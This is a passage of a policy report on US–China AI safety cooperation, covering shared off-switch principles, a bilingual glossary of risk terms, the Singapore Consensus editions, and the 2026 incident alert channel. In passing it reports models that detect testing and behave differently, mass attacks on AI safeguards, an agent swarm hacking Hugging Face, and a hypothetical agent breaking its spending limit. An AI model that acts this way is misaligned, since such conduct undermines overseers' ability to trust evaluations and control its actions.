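The off-switch shows both the agreement and its limits. Under the EU's AI Act, people must be able to interrupt a high-risk system with a stop button or similar control. A framework from TC260, China's cybersecurity standards committee, calls for "circuit breakers" and "one-click control". Singapore's IMDA recommends running a kill switch on a separate layer that the agent can't tamper with. An engineer could plausibly design one mechanism to meet all three. But the officials have not agreed on how to test it, how quickly it must work or what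 counts as a failure. The other nine principles also lack a common pass mark.

The method also favours agreement, because researchers who look for recommendations that several countries share will find some. The result can't show how large the disagreements are. The recommendations existed before the companion report, so the report didn't cause the overlap it describes. It records good practice agreed among individual experts, and it is useful because Chinese and Western engineers can see in one place which controls they both recommend.

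It also leaves out a danger that greatly concerns many of the people behind the consensus documents. The ten principles address agents that malfunction or that somebody misuses or compromises. Bengio and colleagues did not cover agents that work exactly as built but pursue the wrong goals.

### A glossary with two sets of definitions

The glossary by the Brookings Institution and Tsinghua University has the more modest purpose of letting readers compare each side's definitions. Participants in their dialogue on AI and national security realised early on that they couldn't understand each other's views precisely without defining their terms, according to a transcript from Brookings (2025). Each side writes its own definitions rather than negotiating common ones.

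Brookings published the American half, *Glossary of artificial intelligence terms* (2024), in August 2024. At a meeting in Munich in February 2025, the two sides proposed 20 terms related to AI risk and defined nine of them, according to *Glossary Research on Artificial Intelligence Risks (Part I)* (2025), from Tsinghua's Center for International Security and Strategy. After that meeting, the American experts added nine terms in March 2025 and one more in January 2026. By June 2026 each side had published three reports on terms, according to Xiao, Sun and colleagues (2026) in *中美人工智能发展、应用与治理*, a collection of Chinese essays on AI in the two countries.

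"Loss of control" was added in January 2026, and the American and Chinese definitions clearly differ. The American experts define it as a situation in which people cannot direct or oversee an AI system, for instance because the system is misaligned or can deceive people or copy itself. The Chinese experts report in Tsinghua CISS's *Glossary Research on Artificial Intelligence Risks (Part II)* (2026) that Chinese literature has no established definition of the term for AI, and they start from its general meaning, the opposite of control. Tsinghua CISS gives this two dimensions. The first is that people lose the ability to operate and manage a system, which is close to the American meaning, and the second is that the system itself fails to work according to set rules or human wishes.

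Suppose a company's AI purchasing agent ignores its spending limit, and staff notice and switch it off within a minute. This fits the second Chinese dimension because the agent broke its rules, but it probably doesn't fit the American definition, because staff could still oversee and stop the agent. If the two governments promised to warn each other about any loss of control, they could disagree in good faith about whether to report this case.

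Chinese officials already use "loss of control" in more than one way. According to a Carnegie Endowment commentary (2025), TC260's framework covers loss of human control over advanced AI, but it also warns of "loss of control" over knowledge of nuclear, biological and chemical weapons. In the second case, people lose control of information, and the AI system may be working normally.

The two sides also treat autonomous weapons differently. The American experts use a Defense Department definition, under which a weapon is autonomous if, once activated, it can select and attack targets without further human action. The Chinese glossary from Tsinghua CISS quotes a government paper proposing that states ban "unacceptable" autonomous weapons and regulate "acceptable" ones. Unlike the American definition, the Chinese passage includes a position on what the law should be.

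The glossary is of little direct use for evaluation. Most of its terms are military, and the American half has no entry for a benchmark, a red-team test or an evaluation. In the essay for China Focus, Li praises the glossary's definition of "frontier model" and considers the work more precise than anything the US government has produced on AI terms. However, the American half doesn't define "frontier model", and it takes many of its other definitions directly from government documents. It also stresses that none of its definitions is official. The glossary is best described as a partly shared vocabulary, because it shows each side what the other means by its terms but doesn't get them to agree on definitions.

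### Formal standards

Americans and Chinese have more opportunity to write formal standards together than the political climate suggests, because both countries' national standards bodies belong to the joint AI committee of ISO and the International Electrotechnical Commission (IEC). Bengio and colleagues drew their stages of an AI system's life partly from two of the committee's standards, ISO/IEC 22989, on AI concepts and terms, and ISO/IEC 42001, on how an organisation should manage AI. Neither standard is a procedure for testing a frontier model for dangerous abilities.

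A closer match comes from the International Telecommunication Union, a UN agency, which published requirements and evaluation methods for agents built on large models in March 2025. Bengio and colleagues adopted its description of an agent as a system that perceives, plans, remembers and acts. Formal standards work has therefore reached the testing of agents, but this isn't evidence of joint American and Chinese authorship. Such authorship is generally hard to trace because ISO and IEC do not name the experts who draft their standards, so American and Chinese engineers could have worked on the same testing standard without the text showing it.

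In the clearest example of joint drafting, Alibaba and two American companies, Cisco and Okta, wrote a draft for the Internet Engineering Task Force, which sets many of the internet's technical rules. The draft covers permissions rather than testing, with a framework for authorising what AI agents do, including when one agent passes a task to another. All three companies have a commercial reason to agree, because an agent that can't prove its authority to another company's service is less useful to customers. Companies don't lose sales when two countries test AI for bioweapon skills differently, so joint standards on compatibility may well come before joint standards on dangerous abilities.

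For now, the governments are mostly writing their own standards. NIST started an initiative on standards for AI agents in 2026. TC260 is drafting a basic specification for agent safety, and another Chinese committee is working on identity codes for agents. Allies have again cooperated more closely. In May 2026 the cybersecurity agencies of Australia, Canada, New Zealand, the United Kingdom and the United States issued joint guidance on adopting agents carefully.

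The shared texts draw heavily on national ones. The Network relied on the NIST draft, Bengio and colleagues catalogued existing frameworks, and the two halves of the glossary quote the American military's dictionary and a Chinese national standard on AI terms. There would be better evidence that a common standard was emerging if national texts drew on the shared ones. One early sign would be a revision of the NIST guide that adopted something from the Network's text, although that text was only five months old in December 2026 and governments revise such documents slowly.

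Of the shared evaluation practices, common software is the closest to routine use. Members of the Network recommend two testing tools, Britain's Inspect and Singapore's Moonshot, which both provide ready-made ways to query models, handle errors and keep logs. Anthropic's Petri, in which an AI auditor builds simulated situations and other models grade the results, has also spread beyond Anthropic. Anthropic and OpenAI used it in a joint evaluation, and the UK AI Security Institute used it in its own tests. But a common tool doesn't guarantee comparable scores, because its users still choose the prompts, settings and number of attempts.

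The EU has gone furthest in setting requirements for evaluations. Companies can sign its code of practice for general-purpose AI to help show that they comply with the AI Act. For the most capable models, the code requires evaluations that others can reproduce and whose results hold up both within the test and outside it. These rules apply across 27 countries, but the EU published them a year before the Network finished its guide, so the guide can't have led to them.

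## What the workshops and dialogue series produced

The glossary, the IDAIS statements and both editions of the Singapore Consensus came out of meetings between American, Chinese and other experts. Most of these meetings belonged to three series. The table also includes a workshop at Fudan University in Shanghai as an example of a one-off event. The table's details come mainly from Li's essay for China Focus and the Singapore documents.

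| Series | Meetings | Who attends | Who pays or hosts | Known results besides a statement |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| IDAIS | Five since October 2023: near Oxford, then in Beijing, Venice, Shanghai and London | Senior AI scientists and some scholars of governance | The Safe AI Forum, a US-based organisation, convenes it | None |
| Brookings–Tsinghua dialogue | At least twelve since October 2019 | Nearly 40 American and Chinese experts | The Berggruen Institute and the Minderoo Foundation pay | The glossary |
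| Singapore exchanges | Two: April 2025 and May 2026 | More than 100 people each time, from companies, universities, governments and non-profits | Singapore's government hosts | Two editions of a research agenda, and a companion report on agents |
| Fudan workshop | One: 10 March 2026 | Safe AI Forum researchers and Chinese scholars | Fudan University hosted | None |

The counts are not exact. IDAIS's *Bringing together senior scientists from around the world to mitigate extreme risks* lists only the first four meetings, so the evidence for the London meeting is Li's essay, which mentions no statement from that meeting. Li cites material from 2024 for the twelve Brookings–Tsinghua rounds, so the total may be higher now.

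IDAIS relies on famous scientists. Its three-day Venice meeting in September 2024 brought together three winners of the Turing Award, computing's highest honour: Bengio, Andrew Yao and Geoffrey Hinton. Governance experts such as Xue Lan of Tsinghua and Gillian Hadfield of Johns Hopkins also attended, according to *Scientists Call for Global AI Safety Preparedness to Avert Catastrophic Risks* (2024), from the research organisation FAR.AI. FAR.AI's profiles in *International Dialogues on AI Safety* show that Yao signed the first three statements and Hinton the second and third. Their names help an appeal reach ministers, but a joint experiment would need things like research staff with months to spare, computing power and permission to share results. No account of IDAIS mentions such a project.

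At Fudan, the two sides compared how their countries regulate frontier AI and discussed international coordination. The workshop is a sign only that people were still meeting, though Li, who once held a research post at the Fudan institute that reported it, treats it as a sign that cooperation survived the political freeze. It reaches grade two on the five-grade scale of follow-through, while the three dialogue series reach grade three because they produced joint texts.

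### What changed between the Singapore editions

The Singapore Conference on AI calls its Consensus a "living document", and the 2026 edition is a revision of the earlier text. Comparing the two editions is therefore a fairly direct way to see what happened to one list in the year after it appeared.

Most of the research agenda is the same in both editions. Contributors want better tests for dangerous abilities, secure access for outside examiners, methods that let weaker systems oversee stronger ones, and research into how models work internally. They also kept many sentences almost word for word, including a remark that secure infrastructure for audits is known to be possible.

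The largest addition is a chapter on society's resilience to AI failures, which the 2025 text from the Singapore Conference on AI covered in one paragraph at the end of its chapter on control. Much of the new chapter is older material on tracking AI models and content, moved from elsewhere. New sections cover open-weight models (those whose parameters anyone can download), the safety of agents, and interactions between agents that serve different people. Bengio and colleagues also added two problems that had become pressing. Some models recognise when they are being tested and behave differently, and developers now use their strongest models internally, including to check the safety of other models, before any outsider has examined them.

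Several topics that had their own passages in 2025 no longer do:

- metrology, the science of making measurements precise and repeatable;
- corrigibility, which means that a system lets authorised people correct it or shut it down;
- "model organisms", deliberately flawed models on which researchers try out safety methods;
- targeted editing of a trained model;
- ways to stop people from copying a closed model by training another one on its outputs.

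Off-switches were also cut from the main report, but they appear in the companion report. Bengio and colleagues don't explain the cuts. The companies involved have directly opposed commercial interests on copying, which may have made agreement harder, but a lack of space would explain the omission just as well.

The change most relevant to rival states is in the "areas of mutual interest", where contributors think competitors could share work without giving up much. The table compares the subjects given this label.

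| Subject | 2025 | 2026 |
|---|---|---|
| Risk thresholds | Yes | Yes |
| Tests for dangerous abilities | Some of them | Yes |
| Shared incident reporting | Yes | Yes |
| Assessing companies' risk management | Yes | Only in general terms |
| Hardware that can prove a commitment | Only in general terms | Yes |
| Filters that keep harmful material out of training data | No | Yes |
| Managing the risks of open-weight models | No | Yes |
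| Standards for how agents identify themselves and communicate | No | Yes |

The list has grown, and the 2026 section on dangerous abilities drops the earlier warning about sharing ways to elicit dangerous behaviour. Only the general exception for sensitive intellectual property remains.

Between 2025 and 2026, the treatment of hardware changed in a way that should be more acceptable to rival governments. The 2025 contributors had discussed chips that could block or halt a computing job if it failed an authentication check. A government would be reluctant to accept that from a rival, since it would give someone else some control over its computers. The 2026 passage is about chips that produce trustworthy records of who ran what, where and how much, while the user decides what to disclose.

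### What had been achieved since 2025

The 2026 edition is the closest thing to a progress report in any of the series, because Bengio and colleagues begin most sections with a short update. Some of the news is good. In an experiment by O'Brien and colleagues, removing text about biological hazards from a model's training data made it over ten times more resistant to relearning that knowledge than methods applied after the initial training did. Frontier models now make up fewer facts. Developers have made their safeguards much harder to break, and some now study a model's internal workings when checking its behaviour.

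Other results are discouraging. One competition produced more than 60,000 successful attacks on the safeguards of 19 AI products. Apollo Research, a company that tests models for deception, found that a version of Claude remarked on being tested so often that the results were not reliable evidence of how well aligned it was.

Models' resistance to tampering may have improved. According to findings reported in 2025, a few dozen steps of harmful retraining could often undo a model's protections. According to those reported in 2026, the best methods for removing dangerous knowledge withstood several hundred steps. The two figures describe somewhat different techniques, however, so the real gain is uncertain.

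These updates track the science but contain almost nothing about cooperation. The main report names no project that institutions in rival states are running together, and it credits none of the year's results to the 2025 list. Even joint work by allies is missing. The section on benchmarks calls for safety tests in many languages and cites a 2024 paper, but it doesn't mention the multilingual exercise that Singapore and Japan led in 2025. Staff of Singapore's IMDA helped write the document, so the omission is unlikely to be due to ignorance. The document was probably intended as a summary of research problems rather than a record of who had worked on them together.

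Readers can learn little about cooperation from the updates, and incident reporting is an example. In both editions, the contributors asked for companies and countries to pool their findings, using the same aviation analogy. Their 2026 example of progress is a report by Anthropic that it had detected and blocked an attempt to automate cyberattacks with Claude in September 2025. That report is one company publishing its own findings, which is not the pooling the contributors asked for.

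The list had some connection to joint American and Chinese work. Bengio and colleagues support the idea of areas of mutual interest by citing the 2025 Carnegie and Concordia AI report on AI safety as a public good. This kind of follow-through, in which one joint text cites another for support, can continue for years without an experiment.

Bengio and colleagues also think that existing methods could have prevented many recent incidents, but that companies lacked the incentives to use them. If they are right, joint research would have done little to prevent those incidents, and a shared commitment to apply known safeguards would have done more.

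### More Chinese companies, fewer academics

Chinese participation rose between the 2025 and 2026 editions, according to their lists of names. About 15 of the 113 people listed in 2025 (13 percent) gave a Chinese institution, compared with 22 of 120 (18 percent) in 2026. These counts include committee members, writers and organisers as well as ordinary contributors. On the steering committee, the number from Chinese institutions rose from two of eight to five of fourteen.

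The bigger change is in where these people work. The 2025 list had no one from a Chinese company, while the 2026 list has one person each from Alibaba, Ant Group, ByteDance, Huawei and RealAI. The number from Tsinghua fell from eight to three, and the number from the Chinese Academy of Sciences and the Beijing Academy of Artificial Intelligence combined fell from three to zero. The large Western developers (OpenAI, Google DeepMind, Anthropic, Meta and Microsoft) went from ten contributors to six, one more than the Chinese companies had.

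Concordia AI, a Beijing organisation, gained the most influence. In 2025 it supplied two ordinary contributors, who commented on the text. In 2026 its founder, Brian Tse, sat on the steering committee, a colleague was one of three lead writers, and two others worked in the secretariat with staff from IMDA and the Future of Life Institute, an American non-profit.

Company employees, unlike professors, can change how a widely used model works. Their participation matters most for the companion report, since Alibaba and Huawei build agents. But all the contributors took part as individuals, and listing an employee as a contributor doesn't commit the company to anything. Better evidence of follow-through would be a Chinese developer's safety policy that adopted one of the ten principles and cited the report.

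### Two requests from Venice

IDAIS participants have refined their requests over successive meetings. They set out red lines in Beijing, discussed in Venice how to enforce them, and asked in Shanghai for red lines whose observance others could check. This is a sensible progression, but the published summaries of the later meetings contain no account of which governments or companies had acted on the earlier requests. A series could track this by opening each statement with what had happened to the requests in the last one.

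In the Venice statement of September 2024, scientists called on states to prepare together for AI emergencies. Enough time has passed to judge fairly whether states followed through. Under the plan, according to IT-Online, national AI safety authorities would meet and commit to registering models, disclosing information about them, reporting incidents, drawing up contingency plans and setting tripwires (warning signs that trigger a response). Noema's *AI Safety Is A Global Public Good* adds that the scientists wanted an international body to bring these authorities together.

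Two months later, governments founded the Network. It grew out of the Seoul summit, has no Chinese member and works on evaluation rather than emergencies, so it is not the body in question.

The American and Chinese governments then diverged on whether any global body was desirable. At the UN in September 2025, Kratsios rejected global governance of AI, and about five weeks later President Xi Jinping proposed a World AI Cooperation Organization. That December, experts at the Athens Roundtable, an annual meeting on AI governance, were still trying to clarify what institutions and infrastructure the world would need to prepare for serious incidents, according to The Future Society's *Serious AI Incident Prevention Preparedness Athens 2025 Report* (2026).

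The UN's dialogue on AI governance in the summer of 2026, a global forum of a sort, did not lead quickly to emergency plans, and Brookings' *A summer of AI summits reveals a widening US-China divide* suggests why. In more than 1,500 written submissions, most groups ranked safety first, but governments ranked help with building their own AI capacity first. The United States took part only at working level, and its representative stressed adoption and economic growth. Washington and Beijing opened an official channel on AI that year, the closest they have come to meeting the Venice request, but as of December 2026 they had announced no agreement that combined registration, tripwires and contingency plans.

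The scientists in Venice also wanted national authorities to require developers to present a *safety case*, a structured argument that a system is acceptably safe, before deploying a model with capabilities beyond set limits. They wanted these cases to be "high-confidence", so a developer would have to do more than report that its tests had found nothing alarming.

This request has been discussed more than it has been turned into rules. The Future Society reports that participants at the Athens Roundtable held a closed session on "viable diplomatic pathways" to measurable, enforceable red lines. Fifteen months after Venice, they were still looking for a way to establish the limits that would trigger the requirement. In July 2026, Bengio and colleagues listed defining clear red lines for loss of control as a research priority. They also noted that some companies had revised their safety frameworks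 after models crossed earlier thresholds, which weakens the idea of a fixed limit.

Another obstacle is that, according to Bengio and colleagues, established evaluation methods cannot give high-confidence estimates of the worst a model might do. A government that applied the Venice standard strictly would therefore have to block every model beyond the limits, at least for now. Some of the scientists might welcome that, but it helps explain why no government has rushed to adopt the standard. The EU's code of practice moves in the same direction by requiring reproducible evaluations, but the EU adopted it alone.

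Both requests have therefore led to restatements and meetings between rivals, the first two grades of follow-through, but not to an agreed definition or a number that a later group could build on.

### Trust and access as the product

The people who run the dialogues respond to this kind of accounting by saying that the conversation itself is the main result. Xiao Qian, who works at the Tsinghua centre that runs the Chinese side of the Brookings dialogue, argues in *AI Safety Is Where U.S.-China Cooperation Still Matters* (2026) that exchanges between experts are valuable because they "help reduce misunderstanding". Xiao writes that such talks have covered loss of control, cyberattacks, biological risks, terminology and confidence-building measures.

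Xiao argues that as AI systems become more autonomous and harder to understand, a government may be unable to tell an accident from an attack. If an AI agent built in one country disrupted a power company in the other, officials who knew how the other side tests its agents, and whom to ask, would have a better chance of recognising a malfunction. Dialogue could have this benefit without producing a joint paper, and if it worked perfectly, the public might never hear of the incident.

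American participants make a similar case. In *From Geneva*, Hass and Edelman (2026) draw on seven years of experience in an unofficial dialogue on AI and national security to argue that it is important to keep such talks going despite strategic competition. Like Xiao, they know the work firsthand and have an interest in seeing it continue.

The usual precedent for these dialogues is the Pugwash conferences, where scientists from both sides of the Cold War discussed nuclear weapons. Noema credits them with influence on the Partial Test Ban Treaty, the Non-Proliferation Treaty and several other agreements. The first conference was in 1957 and the test ban came in 1963, so by that standard IDAIS, which began in 2023, has had little time. Noema's publisher, the Berggruen Institute, helps fund the Brookings–Tsinghua dialogue, so Noema isn't a neutral judge. Even if Pugwash did influence those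 treaties, the AI dialogues may not have a similar effect.

Trust is hard to measure, but the clearest sign of it would be dialogue participants who later advised official talks. Li writes that the scientists at IDAIS are the same people who advise their governments, but names nobody who moved from a dialogue into the US–China talks. The claim also fits badly with Li's complaint that Americans in unofficial dialogues rarely overlap with those who brief Congress. Li's best example of someone who carried ideas from research into government is Jade Leung, who left Oxford's Centre for the Governance of AI and became chief technology officer of the British institute. She is a good example of influence, but on a US ally, so her case is weak evidence of trust between the United States and China.

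Timing is weaker evidence. In April 2024, Ryan Hass of Brookings and a co-author published an article on laying the groundwork for an official AI dialogue, and the two governments met in Geneva the next month. Governments usually need more than a few weeks to arrange such a meeting, so the article is unlikely to have caused it, though earlier private conversations might have helped.

The 2025 Singapore Consensus had no contributors from the China Academy of Information and Communications Technology, the ministry think tank that supplied two in 2026. This suggests that the exchange had come somewhat closer to Chinese policymaking. The 2026 list included no American federal official, so access to policymakers seems to have grown only on the Chinese side.

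Trust also depends on the same people coming back, which happened more in some series than in others. Yao's signatures and Bengio's presence from the first IDAIS meeting to the one in Shanghai suggest a stable core. In Singapore, only about five of the 22 people from Chinese institutions in 2026 had also appeared in 2025. That turnover brought in the companies, but most of the newcomers had not built relationships through the first exchange.

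Organisers could settle much of this without revealing what anyone said, by publishing who attended each round and, a few years later, which attendees had joined a delegation, briefed a minister or written a rule.

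## The US–China talks and the incident alert channel

Incident reporting is the only one of the six recurring areas that the American and Chinese presidents have taken up themselves. It had been on experts' lists since October 2023 and on the Seoul leaders' list since May 2024. In September 2026, Donald Trump and Xi Jinping agreed to set up an *incident channel* for their governments to warn each other of serious events involving AI systems. By early December neither government had published rules for using it.

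### One meeting in Geneva

In November 2023, the month of the Bletchley summit, the United States and China recognised that they needed formal talks on AI, according to Sandia National Laboratories' *Challenges and Opportunities for US China Collaboration on Artificial Intelligence Governance* (2025). Their officials met in Geneva in May 2024.

The United States sent a team of technical experts headed by Tarun Chhabra of the White House and Seth Center of the State Department, while China sent political and foreign policy officials. Brookings' *How the US and China can cooperate to reduce urgent AI risks* calls this a mismatch. According to Asia Society, the Chinese foreign ministry's department for North America and Oceania led for Beijing, with support from other bodies including the ministries for science and industry. Geopolitechs' *China Announces New U.S.-China AI Dialogue After Trump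 Visit* suggests that Washington wanted a specialised forum for managing AI risks, whereas Beijing saw the talks more as a way to steady the whole relationship, as climate talks once had.

Sandia National Laboratories judged the results modest. Later in 2024, Presidents Biden and Xi affirmed in Lima that humans must keep control of the decision to use nuclear weapons. Asia Society, writing before the 2026 talks began, called this the two countries' only concrete understanding on AI.

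The Geneva talks had no second round. Asia Society attributes this mainly to how the American side staffed them. Center's State Department post has also disappeared. One former official told the Los Angeles Times that they had urged the incoming Trump team to continue the dialogue but found little interest. The new talks could be just as fragile, because the American side depends heavily on one person, Treasury Secretary Scott Bessent.

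### The trade negotiators take over

Before Trump's visit to Beijing in May 2026, officials quietly discussed reviving talks on an emergency channel, according to the Los Angeles Times' *Fears of an AI breakthrough force the U.S. and China to talk* (2026). During the visit, Bessent went further, announcing that the two countries would set up a protocol of best practices to keep criminals and other non-state actors from exploiting the most powerful models (Lawder, *US, China Are Discussing AI Guardrails to Safeguard Most Powerful Models*, 2026).

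Five days later the Chinese foreign ministry confirmed only that the presidents had agreed to hold a dialogue between governments, according to Xinhua's *China, U.S. agree on intergovernmental dialogue on AI* (2026). The White House didn't mention the protocol either when it described the dialogue in September. Bessent may have announced something the two sides had only discussed, so there is reason to be cautious about his later statements.

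The first session took place in New York on 20 September, during trade talks between Bessent and the Chinese vice-premier He Lifeng. China's commerce ministry called it the first dialogue on AI under the two countries' economic and trade consultations, according to Global Times' *China, US hold first dialogue on AI* (2026). The session was the second official US–China meeting on AI if Geneva counts, and the first under Trump.

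Paul Triolo, a consultant who follows Chinese technology policy, had expected the officials to try to agree on basic terms, such as a definition of a frontier AI model, according to the Washington Examiner's *US and China reportedly set to have artificial intelligence talks in September*. Neither government has announced a definition. Bessent said the United States had proposed a notification system for AI incidents that could threaten national security, but he didn't explain how it would work, according to Lim and Kok (2026) in *Despite trust deficit, US and China explore alert system for AI safety*.

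The AI talks had therefore moved from diplomats and security staff to the officials who negotiate tariffs. The clear advantage is that Bessent and He meet often and have their presidents' attention. But a quarrel over trade could now stop the work on AI. Kimmel's account of earlier US–Chinese talks that collapsed over unrelated disputes suggests the risk is real.

### Two versions of the September agreement

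Trump and Xi met in Washington on 24 September. The White House published its summary late on 25 September, and the Chinese government published its own on the 26th. The table compares the two versions, as given in The Korea Times' *Trump, Xi agree to establish AI communication channel* (2026) and International Business Times' *U.S. And China Vow Greater Cooperation On AI* (2026).

| | White House | Chinese State Council |
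|---|---|---|
| Name of the talks | U.S.-China Super Intelligence (SI) Dialogue | China-U.S. AI Dialogue |
| Status of the talks | The two countries "established" them | The two sides agreed on establishing them |
| Purpose | To exchange views on the risks and benefits of SI | To exchange views on the risks and benefits of AI |
| Next exchange | "By November 2026" | "In November 2026" |
| Channel | Agreed to establish one for SI incidents | Agreed to establish one for AI incidents |

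The versions match closely in substance. In both, the governments agreed to create a channel, so neither claimed that one already existed.

The White House says both countries agreed to use the term "super intelligence", which Trump prefers because he thinks "artificial" makes intelligence sound fake. Chinese officials still say "AI". The two terms probably mean the same thing here, but researchers normally use "superintelligence" for systems far more capable than any human. Under that definition, the American version of the channel would not cover an accident with an ordinary AI agent. US officials probably don't intend this exclusion, but a written definition would rule it out.

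Each government published its own short summary. ABC News' *China and the US agree to set up a new AI safety channel* (2026) describes the Chinese summary as light on details and also covers a separate plan for a memorandum on crisis communications between the two militaries. Hours before the White House published its summary, Kelly, Mishra and Murphy (2026) wrote in *Before the first AI crisis* that the summit had ended without a formal agreement on AI. That is still a fair description, because the two governments issued matching announcements but did not sign a text.

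At a press briefing in Beijing on 28 September, a journalist suggested that the arrangement looked more American than Chinese. The journalist said that China had favoured broad international cooperation, including ethical rules and procedures for keeping AI under human control, while the United States wanted to cover only safety and warnings, and asked whether Beijing was changing its position. Guo Jiakun, the foreign ministry spokesperson, didn't answer directly, according to Sputnik's *中国外交部谈中美人工智能对话机制* (2026). He said that the UN should remain the main forum for governing AI and that China was willing to keep talking to the United States. The journalist's description seems right. Beijing accepted a narrow agreement on one listed area without giving up its wider programme.

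### Bessent's promise and the Shenzhen meeting

On 10 November, Bessent told the National Committee on US-China Relations in New York that the dialogue was meant to guard against shared risks and prevent misunderstandings. He added, "We also expect to exchange best practices for evaluating and testing advanced models", which he said meant testing before release, according to Reuters' *US-China AI cooperation and competition* (2026).

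If it happens, this will be the two rivals' first official work together on evaluations, the area in which American allies have cooperated most. But Bessent described it only as an expectation, and EconoTimes' *U.S.-China AI Talks Are Due in November, but Alert Thresholds Remain Unclear* (2026) points out that China's public summary of the dialogue did not include it. The term "best practices" is also vague. American officials could share them by handing over the NIST draft guide, which is already public, or by explaining how they get a model to reveal dangerous abilities, which Knight and Singer advise against.

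Trump and Xi met in Shenzhen on 19 November, on the sidelines of a summit of Asian and Pacific economies. They talked for about an hour amid new friction over American chip restrictions, according to *Trump, Xi signal closeness in Shenzhen even as trade, tech disputes linger* (Ng, 2026). The three accounts of what they said about AI differ a good deal.

The Chinese account is the most cautious. In Xinhua's *Xi meets Trump, calling for continued efforts to steer China-U.S. relations* (2026), Xi calls for closer communication and coordination to guard against the security risks of AI and keep it under human control. Trump proposes more cooperation on farm products, energy and "super intelligence". Xinhua reports an agreement to draw up an action plan for the overall relationship but does not mention guardrails, the incident channel or a session of the AI dialogue.

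Trump told NBC that he and Xi had a strong interest in the subject and thought it good to have "at least minimum guardrails", but said they "didn't get into the definition", according to BigGo Finance's *US, China Leaders Agree on "Minimum Guardrails" for AI at Third Summit* (2026). Trump's words describe a shared opinion, though BigGo Finance presents them as an agreement to establish guardrails. Without a definition, nobody could tell whether either country had kept to such an agreement, and China has not confirmed that one exists.

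Bessent gave the third account on CNBC the next day, and its main result was about weapons. He said the presidents had agreed that humans should always be involved in "any military decisions that SI makes", and that AI should not act autonomously in "major military actions", according to AsiaOne's *Trump, Xi agreed that military AI decisions should involve humans, Bessent says* (2026). A drone that picks its own target in a small skirmish would break the first rule but perhaps not the second. Either rule would go well beyond the Lima statement, which covered only nuclear weapons. But Xi's line about human control in the Chinese account is general and doesn't mention the military. Udinmwen (2026) also wrote on 28 November, in *Trump and Xi agreed to keep humans in charge of military AI*, that neither side had explained how the understanding would work.

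The best-supported result of the Shenzhen meeting is therefore modest. Both presidents spoke in favour of cooperating on AI, and both governments say the technology should remain under human control.

### Did the November exchange take place?

There is no public evidence that officials held a separate session of the dialogue in November. Two days before the Shenzhen meeting, the governments had still not announced a date for one. After the meeting, in *中美人工智能对话，下一步该谈什么*, a 24 November column for the Chinese business outlet Caixin, Abiri (2026) said only that the two countries had planned the next dialogue for that month.

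The exchange may have been the presidents' conversation. The Korea Times had suggested in September that the White House seemed to be referring to the Shenzhen meeting, and Bessent said beforehand that the meeting would advance the dialogue. If so, both governments could say that they had met their deadline. But a few minutes on AI, in an hour that also covered trade, energy and Taiwan, would not have been enough to compare testing methods. Officials could also have met privately. Trump and Xi expect to meet again in mid-December at the G20 summit in Miami, where the governments could report any progress.

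### What a working channel needs

Sun Chenghao, a research fellow at Tsinghua University, thinks the channel could become the first US–Chinese mechanism specifically for AI crises. Part of its appeal is that it only requires the governments to accept that both are vulnerable, not to trust each other first. Sun told Lim and Kok that it would need designated points of contact, a way to classify incidents and procedures for emergencies. Christopher LaRoche stresses in the Bulletin of the Atomic Scientists that the two countries lack both shared criteria for when to notify each other and a common understanding of how to respond. The channel would also need to protect secrets, because neither government will report an incident if the report reveals too much.

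| Requirement | What it would settle | What the governments have made public |
|---|---|---|
| Threshold | Which incidents call for an alert | Only general phrases: incidents that are "serious" or could threaten national security |
| Named contacts | Who sends and who receives an alert at any hour | Nothing |
| Duty to reply | How fast the other side must answer, and with what | Nothing |
| Protection of secrets | What a report may leave out, and how the receiver may use it | Nothing |

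In July 2026, a swarm of 700 OpenAI agents hacked Hugging Face, a platform where developers share AI models. The details above would matter if such agents broke into a similar platform run by a Chinese company.

American officials would first have to decide whether to report an incident. A break-in at a commercial website is arguably serious, but it may not threaten national security. The two countries' experts also define "loss of control" differently, so an incident could meet the Chinese definition but not the American one.

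The Americans would then have to reach a Chinese official. In 1999, after American aircraft accidentally bombed the Chinese embassy in Belgrade, US officials could not get through to their Chinese counterparts. A list of phone numbers would help only if the person who answers is allowed to talk before the leadership has settled on a position. A duty to reply within a few hours, even just to confirm receipt, would make silence less likely.

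Chinese engineers would want to know how the agents got in and whether they were still active. A full answer could expose a weakness that other systems share, or show how capable an unreleased model is. Kyle Chan of Brookings suggests starting with limited technical information that doesn't reveal sensitive details. In this case, the Americans could perhaps share the time of the attack, the addresses it came from and a statement that nobody had ordered it.

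The channel Bessent describes also has a gap, because each government would warn the other only about incidents involving its own models. But here the victims might notice first, and Chinese officials would need to ask whether the agents were American and whether the attack was deliberate. Tsinghua's Center for International Security and Strategy warns that a government could easily mistake an AI-enabled cyber incident for intentional escalation. To help prevent that, the channel should also let each government ask the other about incidents it detects.

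Governments also don't run most of these systems, so OpenAI would know about the swarm before the White House did. Manoj Harjani, who studies AI governance in Singapore, considers the absence of private companies a key weakness of the plan. Open-weight models make alerting the other government even harder. If a criminal in a third country used a downloaded Chinese model to attack an American hospital, Beijing might learn of the attack from the news.

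Officials may have agreed on more than they have published. Contact details are normally confidential, and only the receiving government needs them. A reporting threshold is harder to keep secret, because companies would have to know which incidents to report. The New York session counts as a meeting, the second grade on the follow-through scale. The September announcements come close to a joint text, although they add no definitions or numbers to those in earlier documents. The channel could reach the top grade, a shared procedure, once both governments rely on it.

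### Why the talks resumed in 2026

Officials told the Los Angeles Times that alarm in both capitals over Mythos, the Anthropic model with unusually strong cyberattack abilities, had prompted the discussions before the Beijing summit. The former official who had failed to interest the Trump team in the dialogue said this had "all changed in the past few weeks". Another official compared the proposed line to existing US–Chinese channels in other fields. Bessent said Beijing wanted to discuss guardrails because the United States was ahead. None of them mentioned Bletchley, IDAIS or the Singapore Consensus.

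The long gap in talks before 2026 also suggests that lists of cooperation areas and smaller incidents were not enough to restart them. Scientists had been asking for incident tracking since 2023, yet the two governments held no official AI talks for more than two years after Geneva. Xiao (2026), in *Beijing and Washington Can Build AI Safety Despite Mutual Distrust*, finds this remarkable, given how quickly AI was developing and how many incidents there had been.

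There is a better case that unofficial dialogues influenced what the governments chose to discuss. In May 2026, a Chinese expert quoted by aisafetychina called a sweeping agreement unrealistic and recommended narrow subjects instead. Two of those subjects, technical exchanges on safety evaluation and a way to communicate about incidents, were on Bessent's agenda by November. Tsinghua's Center for International Security and Strategy also claims that such dialogues build agreement among experts, which can eventually support official talks.

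However, the United States proposed the alert system, and American officials have known about crisis hotlines since the Cold War, so they didn't need a dialogue to give them the idea. The evidence for the dialogues' influence would be stronger if a negotiator named an earlier dialogue as a source, or if an official threshold repeated a definition from one. For now, AI's cyber abilities explain the timing well, and the dialogues may have affected the agenda, but there is no direct sign that the lists affected the timing or the agenda.

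### An alert channel without regulation

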